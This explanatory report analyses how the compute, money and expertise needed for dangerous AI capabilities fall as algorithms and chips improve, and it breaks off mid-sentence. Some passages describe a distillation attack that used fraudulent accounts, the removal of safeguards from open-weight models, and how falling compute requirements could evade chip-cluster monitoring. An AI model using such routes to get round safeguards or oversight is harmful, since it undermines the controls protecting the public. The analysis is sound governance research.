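# How compute and expertise requirements for dangerous AI capabilities change as algorithms improve

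## Routes to a dangerous capability and what each one costs

A dangerous capability is something an AI model can do that would let it or its user cause large-scale harm. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) gives an early list, which includes finding vulnerabilities in computer systems, helping to build new weapons, and creating other AI systems with dangerous capabilities. Most of the attention goes to cyberattacks that a model carries out with little human help and biological weapons that a model helps someone make. The price of computing, the skill required and the time needed keep most people from doing either. All three fall as algorithms, data and chips improve, but they don't fall together or for the same reasons, so it matters which one an argument is about.

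Definitions of a dangerous capability vary. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model, counts two things as cyber danger: a severe attack on critical infrastructure, and a broader shift in the balance towards attackers. It rates the danger as limited if the model adds nothing material relative to comparable open-weight models, meaning models whose parameters (the numbers that training produces) anyone can download, run and modify. As open-weight models improve, the same hacking skill therefore stops counting as an added danger. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) uses a much broader definition, which includes models that could substantially help develop a dangerous successor, or that someone could modify into a dangerous model. Under that definition, a model with no knowledge of viruses or firewalls might still qualify because it is good at AI research.

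### Making a model and running it

Developers measure computation, or compute, in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations. Training compute is the FLOP used to make a model, and inference compute is the FLOP used each time someone runs the finished model. Barnett notes that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs (the chips that do most AI computation) to train but only a few to run.

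Inference compute can vary, though, because a model can work longer on a question before answering. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe particularly large gains from this on complex problems in mathematics, software and science. Extra training can also reduce the compute needed to run a model. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that ten to a hundred times more training compute reduces inference compute by roughly a factor of ten. The developer does the extra training once, and everyone who later runs the model benefits from the saving.

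### Four routes

Someone who wants a dangerous capability can train a model from scratch, adapt an existing one, download and run an open-weight model, or pay for a hosted service, where the model stays on the provider's computers. Adapting a model often involves distillation, which means training it on the outputs of a stronger model. The table gives rough demands for a general-purpose model, and "subject skill" means knowledge of hacking or biology, not machine learning.

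| Route | Money and chips | Machine-learning skill | Subject skill | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train from scratch | Hundreds of millions of dollars at the frontier; tens of thousands of chips | A large expert team | Little to build the model, more to use it | Months or longer |
| Adapt or distil | A small fraction of the above, plus access to a stronger model | A competent practitioner or small team | Some, to choose and check the training material | Days to months |
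| Run an open-weight model | A few data-centre chips, or one ordinary computer for small models | Modest | Whatever the model can't supply | Hours to days |
| Use a hosted service | A few dollars per million words or so | None | Whatever the model can't or won't supply | Minutes |

For the first route, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates that xAI spent about $490 million to train Grok 4. It estimates that the training took 246 million hours of computing on Nvidia's H100 chips, equivalent to running 100,000 chips for a little more than three months. These estimates rest on vague public statements by xAI, so the exact figures deserve little weight. The trend is clearer. If frontier training costs keep growing as they have since 2016, Epoch AI expects the largest runs to cost more than a billion dollars by 2027.

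The training run that produces the released model also accounts for only a minority of research and development compute spending. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put its share at 9.6% for OpenAI, 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax. Z.ai and MiniMax are Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they went public. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and other research. A follower who already knows which ideas work could in principle skip much of this, which would raise the final run's share. MiniMax's higher share is consistent with that explanation, but Z.ai's isn't, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

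Developers also need skilled people. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) found that research staff pay, including equity, made up 29 to 49% of the cost of developing key frontier models. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) caution in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that large training runs are a hard engineering problem, and that owning the chips does not guarantee a powerful model.

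To get from FLOP to dollars, Denain and Wu use this equation:

$$\text{cost} = \frac{\text{FLOP}}{\text{peak FLOP per second} \times \text{utilisation} \times 3600} \times \text{price per chip-hour}$$

Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical speed that a training run achieves. With a peak speed of $9.89 \times 10^{14}$ FLOP per second, a utilisation of 25% and a price of $2 per chip-hour, all within the ranges that Pilz and colleagues assume, a run of $10^{25}$ FLOP takes about 11 million chip-hours and costs $22 million. OpenAI's GPT-4 was the first model to pass that amount of compute. Under the same assumptions, a run of $10^{20}$ FLOP costs about $220. Pilz and colleagues give $10^{20}$ FLOP as the training compute for AlphaFold, a model that predicts the structure of proteins. They warn that specialised biological models of this kind could aid weapons development without needing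 much compute. The price of chips is therefore hardly what keeps people from building such a tool.

Distillation avoids most of the cost of the first route, provided that a stronger model already exists. In an early case that Epoch AI describes, the student model DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities for 3% of the teacher's training compute. Panferov, Melikidze and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization*, made three small models from one with 8 billion parameters. The entries in their cost table, including the cost of running the teacher, add up to $4.4 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, a little under 12% of what the teacher took. The students are weaker, however. The largest averages 61.5 on a set of standard tests against the teacher's 65.0, and the smallest 51.8. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) gives a more striking contrast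 for a model of 8 billion parameters, with about 1.2 million chip-hours from scratch and about 622 by distillation, which is three days or so on eight chips. (The 622 hours can't include the making of the teacher.)

How much of the teacher's ability the student gains depends on the task. *The Distillation Game* (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model, on worked solutions from commercial frontier models. Its accuracy on a set of school maths problems rose from under 1% to between 52 and 55%. On a harder set it reached only 12 to 16%, and training on questions and answers without the working had already brought it to 11%. For a student this small, the frontier models' reasoning therefore added little on hard problems. These maths results can't be converted into figures for hacking or biology, but they are evidence against the idea that distillation copies everything cheaply.

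Distillation near the frontier also requires extensive access to the teacher model. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of drawing over 16 million exchanges from Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic competes with all three and supports export controls on chips, so its account is not neutral. The company argues that distillation at this scale still requires advanced chips, and it expects models made this way to lack the original's safeguards.

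With an open-weight model, someone else has paid for the training. Barnett puts the parameters of the top open models at around one terabyte, which fits on a consumer hard drive. Smaller models need far less storage. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) points to the Qwen family, whose models range from under a billion parameters to frontier scale, and to techniques such as quantisation (storing parameters at lower precision) that cut the memory a model needs. *Small models, big threats* (2026) finds that test scores at a given model size have risen over time, but notes a widespread suspicion that developers tune models to the tests.

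This route gives an attacker privacy. Bengio and colleagues observe that open-weight models let attackers work offline, beyond anyone's oversight, and that users can remove the safeguards. A developer can't take back a model after releasing it. Someone who stole a closed model's parameters would be in much the same position as a user of an open-weight model. Specialised tools are often open already. In one survey that Bengio and colleagues cite, 23% of the highest-performing biological AI tools had high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those were fully open source.

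A hosted service requires almost no upfront spending. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* reports that OpenAI charged $2.50 per million input tokens (words or pieces of words) for GPT-5.4. In the data assembled for *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025), the price of a fixed level of performance fell by a factor of five to ten each year. The cost of running the newest frontier models rose over the same period because those models are bigger and reason for longer. Money is rarely the obstacle for an attacker using a hosted service, but the provider can see and refuse requests, close accounts, and reserve its strongest tools for organisations it has vetted.

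### The cost formula

Two trends lower the cost of training a given capability from scratch. The first is algorithmic progress (sometimes called software progress), the fall in the training compute needed for a fixed capability due to better algorithms or data. The second is improving hardware price-performance, the amount of calculation that a dollar of chips buys. In Pilz and colleagues' model, an investment of $i$ dollars buys a compute budget $b = f_h(i)$, which yields a performance $p = f_a(b)$, so $p = f_a(f_h(i))$.

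Now hold performance fixed. Suppose that since the original run, better methods have cut the FLOP required by a factor $A$, and a dollar buys $H$ times as many FLOP. Then

$$\text{cost today} = \frac{\text{original cost}}{A \times H}$$

Algorithmic and hardware gains multiply, so the cost can fall quickly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes an algorithmic gain of about 3 times a year and calculates that a job needing 10,000 H100s in 2022 would need only about 1,000 in 2024. That reduction comes from algorithms alone, since the chip is the same. Combined with the paper's figure for hardware gains, 1.3 times a year, the algorithmic gain cuts the dollar cost by a factor of about 15 over the two years.

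The usual illustration is an image classifier. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and the Stanford AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2022* (2022) tracked the lowest cost of training a model to label them with 93% accuracy. That cost was $1,112.60 in 2017 and $4.59 in 2021, a drop by a factor of about 242. (The report's text gives 223, which doesn't match its own figures.)

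The formula comes close to this result. Pilz and colleagues report that the price-performance of AI chips doubled about every two years, which makes $H = 4$ over the four years, and that the compute needed for this same accuracy halved every nine months, which makes $A$ about 40. Their product, 161, gives a predicted cost of about $7, with most of the fall coming from algorithms. The real classifier cost slightly less, as expected, since both trends are averages over longer periods and the Stanford figures follow the cheapest entry each year.

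Hardware can matter more when a buyer skips a chip generation. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025) puts the cost of training one language model at $19–32 million on Nvidia's older A100 chips and $8–14 million on H100s. The training target is the same, so $A$ is 1 and $H$ is the whole saving, a factor of roughly 2.3.

Researchers also express algorithmic progress as an increase in effective compute, rather than a decrease in the compute needed to reach a given capability. Epoch AI defines effective compute as training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain. For example, a run of $10^{24}$ FLOP with methods ten times as efficient as an earlier baseline has an effective compute of $10^{25}$ FLOP, so it can reach what would have taken $10^{25}$ FLOP with the baseline methods.

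The formula covers only the cost of compute for one successful training run, not the cost of earlier experiments or salaries. It also assumes that whoever repeats the run has the better algorithms. Pilz and colleagues observe that frontier developers have become reluctant to publish their algorithms, so a latecomer's $A$ may be well below the leader's.

### From a cheap model to an act

The formula has no term for skill in biology or hacking. A model does no harm until someone uses it to carry out a harmful act, and the price of training the model does not directly affect how hard that act is. In biology, Bengio and colleagues report that some experts believe novices still face serious obstacles in getting equipment, obtaining regulated materials and carrying out complex procedures. Some of the skill is also tacit, meaning that people gain it through practice and not from written instructions.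 *The LLM Mirage* (2026) similarly argues that the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, a widely used test of hazardous knowledge, mainly measures a model's knowledge and provides little evidence of competence at a procedure.

A hundredfold drop in the compute barrier could leave the expertise barrier unchanged, or it could lower that barrier too, because a good enough model supplies expertise. This effect is called uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with the resources they would otherwise have. It is often measured against a group that has only the internet. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) groups cyberattackers into tiers and considers whether a model lets someone in one tier perform a task as well as someone in a higher one.

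Some evidence suggests that models can stand in for experts, at least as advisers. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. Troubleshooting a protocol is different from carrying it out, however. Cyberattacks take place on computers, so a model that can operate software may be able to carry them out as well as advise on them. Beam's developer tests for this with 50 exercises in which the model has to break into practice targets on its own.

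Algorithmic progress lowers the expertise barrier as well as the compute barrier, because a fixed budget buys a more capable model, and a more capable model leaves less for its user to know. The effect on expertise is probably uneven. While a model's advice is too unreliable for someone who can't spot the errors, making that model cheaper doesn't help a novice, although it may save an expert a good deal of time. Bengio and colleagues describe an ongoing debate over whether AI mainly helps novices or experts. Helping novices would increase the number of people who could do the harm, whereas helping experts would let roughly the same people do it faster.

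## How fast training requirements fall: estimates from past models

$A$ is the factor by which better methods have cut the training compute needed for a fixed capability. Researchers can't observe it directly, so they infer it from records of past models, using each model's release date, an estimate of its training compute and some measure of its capability. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the usual procedure to the way economists estimate productivity growth, which is the part of economic growth that extra capital and labour don't explain. Algorithmic progress is likewise the rise in capability that extra training compute doesn't explain, so any mistake in measuring compute or capability affects the estimate of progress.

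Researchers estimate how fast training requirements fall in two ways. They can track over time the least compute used to train a model to a given level of capability, or they can fit an equation to data from many models.

### Following the cheapest models

Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI who worked on several of the estimates below, reviewed the field in the Epoch AI newsletter in February 2026. He calls this approach "lines on a graph". It goes as follows:

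1. Choose a capability level, such as a score of 50 on some index.
2. Go through the models that reach it in order of release, and keep only those that took less training compute than every earlier one.
3. Plot the logarithm of their compute against their release dates and fit a straight line.
4. Read the rate from the slope. If the line falls by $s$ orders of magnitude a year, the compute needed falls by a factor of $10^s$ a year and halves every $12 \log_{10}(2)/s$ months.

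Here is an invented example with four models that all score at least 50.

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Cheapest so far? |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | January 2024 | $1 \times 10^{25}$ | Yes, as the first to reach 50 |
| X | April 2024 | $2 \times 10^{25}$ | No |
| Y | July 2024 | $4 \times 10^{24}$ | Yes |
| Z | January 2025 | $1 \times 10^{24}$ | Yes |

The fit leaves out X. The logarithms for W, Y and Z are 25.0, 24.6 and 24.0, and the best line through them falls by 1 over the year. The compute needed for a score of 50 is therefore falling tenfold a year, or halving every 3.6 months.

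Suppose Z's developer never disclosed its training compute, and the table's estimate is too low by a factor of three. With $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP for Z, the same calculation gives 3.3× a year instead of 10×. Real trend lines are often fitted to just as few models, and the compute figures for many of those models are outsiders' estimates.

### Fitting an equation

Line-fitting gives a different estimate at each capability level, and researchers have to choose the levels. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu avoided this in a 2022 study of image classifiers by using a statistical model based on scaling laws, which are regular relationships between an AI model's performance and the resources used to train it. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) explains that this method calculates the rate of progress from the statistical model's parameters, which in effect averages over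 many performance levels. The essay also notes that the method needs a lot of good data, which is scarce, and assumes a particular form of scaling law that is unlikely to be exactly right.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a version that is easy to follow step by step. They first needed a measure of capability that would outlast any single test, since models reach the top scores on most benchmarks within a few years at most. They collected 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks and fitted

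$$\text{score}(m, b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)\big)$$

Here $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, $\alpha_b$ is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 100%. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50% on it. On this scale, the GPT-4 of March 2023 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. This stage uses neither dates nor compute, so the scale doesn't assume a trend in either.

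The next equation brings in training compute $F_m$:

$$C_m = k \ln F_m + b$$

The parameter $k$ is how much capability a model gains from more compute, and $b$ is the quality of its algorithms and data. The two are hard to separate because newer models usually have both better methods and more compute, and either could explain their scores. Ho and colleagues therefore estimated $k$ within families of models that share a training recipe but differ in compute. They had enough data for three families, all from Meta's Llama series. The average $k$ was 0.168, so ten times as much compute adds about 0.39 units of capability.

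With $k$ in hand, they worked out $b$ for each of the other models and found that it rose by 0.297 a year among models at the frontier of capability. The last step converts this rise into the compute it would replace:

$$\text{annual reduction} = \exp\left(\frac{\Delta b}{k}\right) = \exp\left(\frac{0.297}{0.168}\right) \approx 6$$

### The estimates so far

Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown made the best-known early estimate in 2020. They found that matching the accuracy of AlexNet, an influential 2012 neural network, on the ImageNet photographs took 44 times less training compute by 2019, which is a halving about every 16 months. In 2022, Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that the compute requirement for ImageNet halved every nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months. The cost formula in the previous section used their nine-month figure. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites both works for a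 rate of 3× a year, which is rounded up generously from either estimate, since halving every nine months is 2.5× a year and the 2020 figure is 1.7×.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 231 models from 2012 to 2023. It estimated that the compute needed to predict text equally well halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This means the requirement fell by a factor of 2.7 a year, which most people quote as 3×. That became the standard figure, but the original interval was misleadingly narrow. Ho's review for Epoch AI recalculated it with updated data and got 1.5× to 64× a year, around the same central estimate.

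In late 2025, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker estimated that the training requirements for reaching a fixed time horizon fall by 3× to 4× a year. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Ho and colleagues, also in late 2025, arrived at the 6× worked out above.

The highest figure came from Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI. Scher fitted lines to models from 2023 to 2025, using training compute from Epoch AI's database and capability scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. He did this at every fifth point on the index. The median rate across these levels was 16× a year. The mean, weighted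 by how much he trusted each level, was 57×, which he rounded to 60×. He forecast a rate of 20× for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

As a check, Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, used roughly a tenth of the training compute and did better on the benchmarks. A tenfold drop in that time equals about 40× a year. Only the newer model was trained in step-by-step reasoning, but that can't fully explain the drop, because the two base models scored close to each other before any such training.

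In the February 2026 review, Ho's own best guess is that the requirement falls about 10× a year, counting all training compute, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. He says this guess might change from one day to the next. He also makes a simple comparison between OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, and GPT-3, from 2020. They used about the same amount of training compute, but gpt-oss-20b does far better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. Given how MMLU scores rise with compute, the difference implies a lower rate of 2× to 5× a year.

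Work published in the second half of 2026 has consisted more of reviews and pooled figures than of new measurements. Barnett cites a range of 3× to 60×, which spans the estimates above. Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, a running list of the institute's work on the subject, includes no new estimate of the rate after Ho's review. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, from October, pools four older estimates into a rate equivalent to 2.5× a year, with a range of about 1.5× to 7.5×. This gives only limited support to low estimates for training, because the paper is mainly about the compute needed to run models. Half of the weight in its pool goes to falling prices for using models, and a sixth goes to a training experiment from which the paper deliberately excludes any gain that depends on the size of the run.

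| Estimate | What it held fixed | Fall in compute per year | Range per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, 2020 | AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet | 1.7× | – |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022 | ImageNet performance, averaged over levels | 2.5× | 1.4× to 8× |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | How well a language model predicts text | 2.7× | 1.8× to 6.4×; later 1.5× to 64× |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | Time horizon | 3× to 4× | 2× to 40× |
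| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Capability score from 38 benchmarks | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| Scher for MIRI, 2025 | Minimum score on an index of ten benchmarks | 16× (median), 57× (weighted mean) | 2× to 200× (forecast) |
| Ho for Epoch AI, 2026 | General capability (a judgement, not a fit) | 10× | 2× to 50× |
| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, 2026 | Task performance, pooled over four sources | 2.5× | 1.5× to 7.5× |

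The figures mostly rise from 2020 to the end of 2025. Progress may have accelerated, but the table is weak evidence for this because the capability held fixed in the estimates also changed over the period. Predicting text is a different achievement from operating software or solving competition mathematics. Developers have also put much of their recent effort into skills that raise scores on the newer indices but barely affect text-prediction scores.

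### What could be wrong with them

Most of the uncertainty comes from having too few models, and defensible analyses of much the same data give rates from 2.7× to 20× a year. The Llama-based estimate depends heavily on which generation is used to calculate $k$. The first two generations give 5× and 4× a year, and Llama 3.1 gives 20×. Ho and colleagues don't know why Llama 3.1 differs and trust it less, but they had no strong reason to exclude it. They also estimated $k$ from every model with a compute figure, which lowers the rate to 2.7×. This uses far more data, but it credits compute with some gains that came from better methods. A plain regression on compute and release date gives 20×.

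The line-fitting estimates vary more. When Ho and colleagues applied that method to their own capability scale, ten overlapping bands of capability gave rates from 2× to 400× a year, with a median of 10×. Seven of Scher's twelve levels gave rates between 8× and 26×, but the level at a score of 45 gave 30,000×. The line for that level covers only seven months and starts with xAI's Grok 3, followed about a week later by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which took much less compute by Epoch AI's estimates. Algorithms did not improve by an order of magnitude in that week. Similarly, GPT-5 followed Grok 4 by about a month, with similar performance and around a fifth of the training compute. Projecting that drop over a year gives a factor of $5^{12}$, or 244 million.

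The weighted mean is sensitive to such cases. Leaving out just the level of 45 would lower Scher's weighted mean from 57× to about 25× but would hardly change the median. The median of 16× is therefore the better summary of his data, and it isn't far from the 10× that Ho and colleagues got with the same method.

One critic of Scher's post attributed its high estimate to two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. The critic argued that their developers had used an enormous amount of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later models could match them with much less compute without much real progress. The critic expected that excluding the two models would bring the result close to the older estimates. When Scher reran the analysis without them, the weighted mean fell from 57× to 44× and the median stayed at 16×. He also noted that Llama 3.1-405B was on the trend for the one level where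 it mattered, and that levels involving neither model had rates of 17× to 26×. The critic withdrew the claim but noted that the fall in the mean was large for removing only two models.

By the end of that exchange they disagreed much less than they had at the start. The critic accepted that 3× a year is too low for the quantity Scher was measuring. Both then made a forecast about the least compute that would train a model to an index score of 65 by 29 September 2026, starting from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which took an estimated $3.8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP a year earlier. Scher's forecast implied a 20-fold reduction, and the critic's about 13-fold. (Scoring them requires the training compute of the cheapest such model, which its developer may not have disclosed.)

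Errors in estimates of undisclosed training compute can bias the trend as well as add noise. The line-fitting method selects the model with the lowest estimated compute at each date, so an estimate that is far too low sets the trend, while one that is far too high often has no effect. Early versions of Scher's analysis gave a rate of about 200× a year because of database errors for a few models. The bias probably grows over time, since more models pass any given capability level each year, which makes it more likely that at least one has a compute estimate that is far too low.

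Missing models can also make the estimated rate of decline too high. Scher's data had no compute estimate for OpenAI's o1, which would have been the first model in Grok 3's score range and plausibly took less compute to train. If so, including o1 would have made the line start lower and fall less steeply. Missing models probably have the same effect at the bottom of the index. GPT-4 scores 21.5, but it is the first model in the data to pass 5, 10, 15 and 20, because weaker predecessors lack either a score or a compute figure. The lines for the lowest levels therefore start from a model that was more capable than those levels required and probably used more compute.

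Developers may also train specifically for benchmarks. If a new model does well on the tests and less well elsewhere, its low training compute is weak evidence of how much compute the capability that the tests are supposed to measure requires. Ho and colleagues checked for this effect by comparing benchmarks on which a leading developer had published a score with benchmarks on which none had. Models appeared 0.12 capability units better on the published ones, equivalent to about two and a half months of progress at the frontier, but the difference was not statistically significant. This is mildly reassuring, but the comparison used only 19 benchmarks and wouldn't detect training that raises scores on both kinds of benchmark but doesn't carry over to real work.

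Targeted training can introduce error into these estimates, but someone who wants a model for hacking can also use it, because the model doesn't need unrelated skills. High scores on hacking tests then matter only if they translate into successful attacks, which none of these estimates measures. Only one of the 38 benchmarks, a set of hacking exercises called Cybench, is devoted to cyberattack skills, and none involves work in a physical laboratory. The estimated rates are for general capability, and training requirements for a particular dangerous skill could fall faster or more slowly.

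Post-training causes a different problem. Developers first pre-train a language model to predict large amounts of text, then post-train it to follow instructions, reason or use tools. The 2024 estimate considered only pre-training, so it underestimates total progress. The newer estimates are based on tests of finished models, so they include the gains from post-training, but their compute figures often leave out the compute used for it, which makes the estimates too high. Scher believed that post-training took less than 10% as much compute as pre-training for the vast majority of the models he analyzed, in which case the error is small, but he named Grok 4 as an exception.

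Developers publish too little data to establish an annual rate of post-training progress. Ho's review for Epoch AI lists the available evidence. Individual techniques from before 2024 usually improved performance as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute would, and the first reasoning models matched a roughly tenfold increase on science and mathematics benchmarks. Anthropic has given a rate of 3× a year for post-training, but calls it informal and offers no reasoning for it. Reasoning models also tend to generate much more text per answer, so some of the compute saved in training is used at inference instead. These estimates of training requirements do not subtract that added compute.

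The most serious objection to the statistical approach is that it doesn't fully account for differences between laboratories' algorithms. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that the 2024 study lacked data on some of these differences and assumed that all laboratories had equally good algorithms at any given time. This assumption does little harm unless the quality of a laboratory's algorithms is related to how much compute it uses. In that case, the study's estimate of how much compute improves performance is wrong, and so is its estimate of the rate of algorithmic progress.

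Suppose, for example, that ten times as much compute adds 10 points of capability, and that everyone's methods improve by 10 points a year. The true rate of progress is then equivalent to a 10× increase in compute each year. Suppose also that the laboratory with more compute has better methods, which add another 5 points. An analyst who compares it with a laboratory that has a tenth of the compute sees a gap of 15 points, attributes all of it to compute and calculates annual progress of $10^{10/15}$, or 4.6×, which is too low. If the laboratory with more compute instead has worse methods, which lower its score by 5 points, the gap is only 5 points and the analyst calculates $10^{10/5}$, or 100×, which is too high.

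Which case is closer to reality isn't obvious. Good researchers may go where the chips are, or a shortage of chips may push a laboratory to find savings. Whitfill used a simulation to show that the bias can be large. Ho, a co-author of the 2024 study, concedes in his review that true growth could be as much as nine times slower than the study estimated, and calls the objection potentially devastating. (Whitfill also found a bug in the study's code, though fixing it barely changed the numbers.)

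Estimating $k$ within a single family of models, as the 2025 benchmark study did, largely removes this bias, but the study's estimate relies on three families from one company. Line-fitting doesn't need a value for $k$, but differences between laboratories can still distort it, because an inefficient leader followed by an efficient rival looks like progress even if neither learned anything new. The critic raised this concern about Grok 3.

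All of the statistical estimates also assume that a better method reduces compute by the same factor in small and large training runs. If the saving grows with the size of the run (scale-dependent improvement), no single rate applies to everyone. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* argues that the standard equation is wrong for this reason.

Training compute requirements very likely fall by a factor of at least several each year. Most of the methods support this, and because they have different weaknesses, their agreement is stronger evidence than any single estimate. The precise rate is less certain. For recent language models, with post-training included, about 10× a year is a reasonable central guess. A rate of 3× is probably too low, and 60× depends too much on a few steep trend lines to be used for planning.

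### Catching up and moving ahead

Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to match a capability level someone has already reached. Frontier progress is the improvement in the best models that comes from better methods, for a given growth in compute. Scher's post for MIRI is explicitly about catch-up progress, which line-fitting can measure fairly directly because the models that caught up exist. Measuring frontier progress requires estimating, for example, how a model trained in 2012 with that year's methods and far more compute would have performed. No one trained such a model, so researchers have to extrapolate from smaller ones.

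Catch-up can be faster because a later developer can train on a stronger model's outputs (distillation), knows that the target is reachable, and may know roughly how the leader got there. Scher kept distilled models in his data because anyone trying to catch up will use whatever existing models they can access, so excluding distilled models would understate how quickly people catch up in practice. Ho and colleagues left them out of their main analysis because they wanted to know what a model's own training compute had contributed.

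The evidence doesn't support attributing the whole gap between 6× and 16× to distillation. When Ho and colleagues added the distilled models back in, their estimate fell slightly, to about 5×. The test is imperfect because developers often don't disclose whether they distilled a model.

Catch-up progress matters more than frontier progress for the spread of dangerous capabilities. Frontier progress helps determine when a dangerous capability first appears and who has it first. After that, a criminal group or a small state only needs to reach a level that someone else has already shown to be possible, and the catch-up rate measures how fast the compute needed for that is falling. Barnett points out that this is a problem for governments that want to restrict dangerous training by monitoring large clusters of chips. If the requirement keeps falling, clusters too small for anyone to monitor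 will eventually be enough, and in the extreme case a single consumer chip would be.

The line follows the most efficient developer in the data at each date, typically a well-staffed company such as DeepSeek or Alibaba. A group without comparable engineers needs more compute than the line indicates, perhaps much more. The fast catch-up rate also reflects how open the field was between 2023 and 2025, and it could fall if leading developers share less.

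How fast the requirement falls also depends on how efficiently the first model was trained. Scher's critic suggested estimating separately how quickly others catch up with developers who used a lot of compute, as xAI did on Grok 3, and how quickly they catch up with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. If the first model with a dangerous capability comes from a developer that used more compute than necessary, the requirement could drop very quickly in the first few months, because more efficient developers already know how to do the same thing with less. If it comes from the world's most efficient developer, others have to wait for new ideas or for access to the model's outputs.

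### The contribution of cheaper chips

Chips improve much more slowly than algorithms, but far more predictably. According to *From AGI to ASI*, the amount of computing a dollar buys has grown by about 1.5× a year for six decades. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses a lower figure of about 1.3× a year for recent AI hardware. At these rates, the price of a fixed amount of computing halves every 20 to 32 months, and the same money buys 3.7 to 7.6 times as much after five years. Algorithmic progress of only 3× a year would cut the compute requirement 243-fold over the same period.

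Leading developers have increased training compute by spending more as well as by using cheaper chips. *From AGI to ASI* estimates that investment in computing hardware grew about 2.5× a year over the last decade, and compute for the largest training runs about 4× a year. A group with a fixed budget gets more compute only as chips get cheaper, so it can fall further behind the leaders even while the cost of any given capability drops.

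The two trends multiply, so how long a cost barrier lasts depends largely on the disputed rate of algorithmic progress. The run of $10^{25}$ FLOP from the previous section cost $22 million. If chips improve by 1.3× a year and algorithms by 3×, the same capability would cost $22,000 after about five years. With algorithmic progress of 10× a year, reaching that price would take two years and eight months, and at 60× about nineteen months. These projections assume that the rate stays constant and that the methods reduce compute by the same factor in a $22,000 run as in one that costs millions.

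## What training experiments show about the causes

Better methods, better data and more compute tend to arrive together, so researchers can't separate their effects using records of past models. In a training experiment, they change one of these and hold the others fixed. To test a method, they train models with and without it at several compute levels and plot each group's error against its compute. The error is usually the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. The gap between the two curves gives the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which the method reduces the compute needed to reach a given error. If models need $6 \times 10^{15}$ FLOP to reach some level of error without the method and $10^{15}$ with it, the gain is 6×.

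The gain from a method may vary with the amount of compute used. If the gain is constant, tests on small models are enough to measure it. If it grows with the size of the training run, the method is a scale-dependent improvement, and the factor $A$ in the cost formula is larger for a big developer than for a small one.

### Two changes that favour large runs

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for a 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023, the total that *Algorithmic progress in language models* implies. They started with a 3.6-million-parameter transformer, a very small version of the 2017 network design that nearly all current language models use. They swapped its components for older versions one at a time and measured how much more compute the model then needed. Better placement of the step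 that keeps the network's internal signals in range cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.87, as did a newer rule for updating the parameters. A newer way of encoding word order cut it by a factor of 1.44. Different schedules for the size of the updates made less than 5% difference.

These savings don't multiply. When the researchers put four older components back at once, efficiency fell by 1.33×, not the 3.43× they would have predicted by multiplying the separate results. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would perform worse than in the Model T. They also found that papers introducing a method tend to report larger gains than later tests do. Multiplying the published gains therefore gives far too high a total.

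The big effect appeared when they compared transformers with LSTMs, an older design that processes text one piece at a time. At a loss that a transformer reaches with about $10^{15}$ FLOP, a modern transformer saved 6.3×. They then trained both designs at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters for the transformers, and fitted a curve to each. With $C$ as training compute and 1.9 as the loss that no model can get below, the curves are

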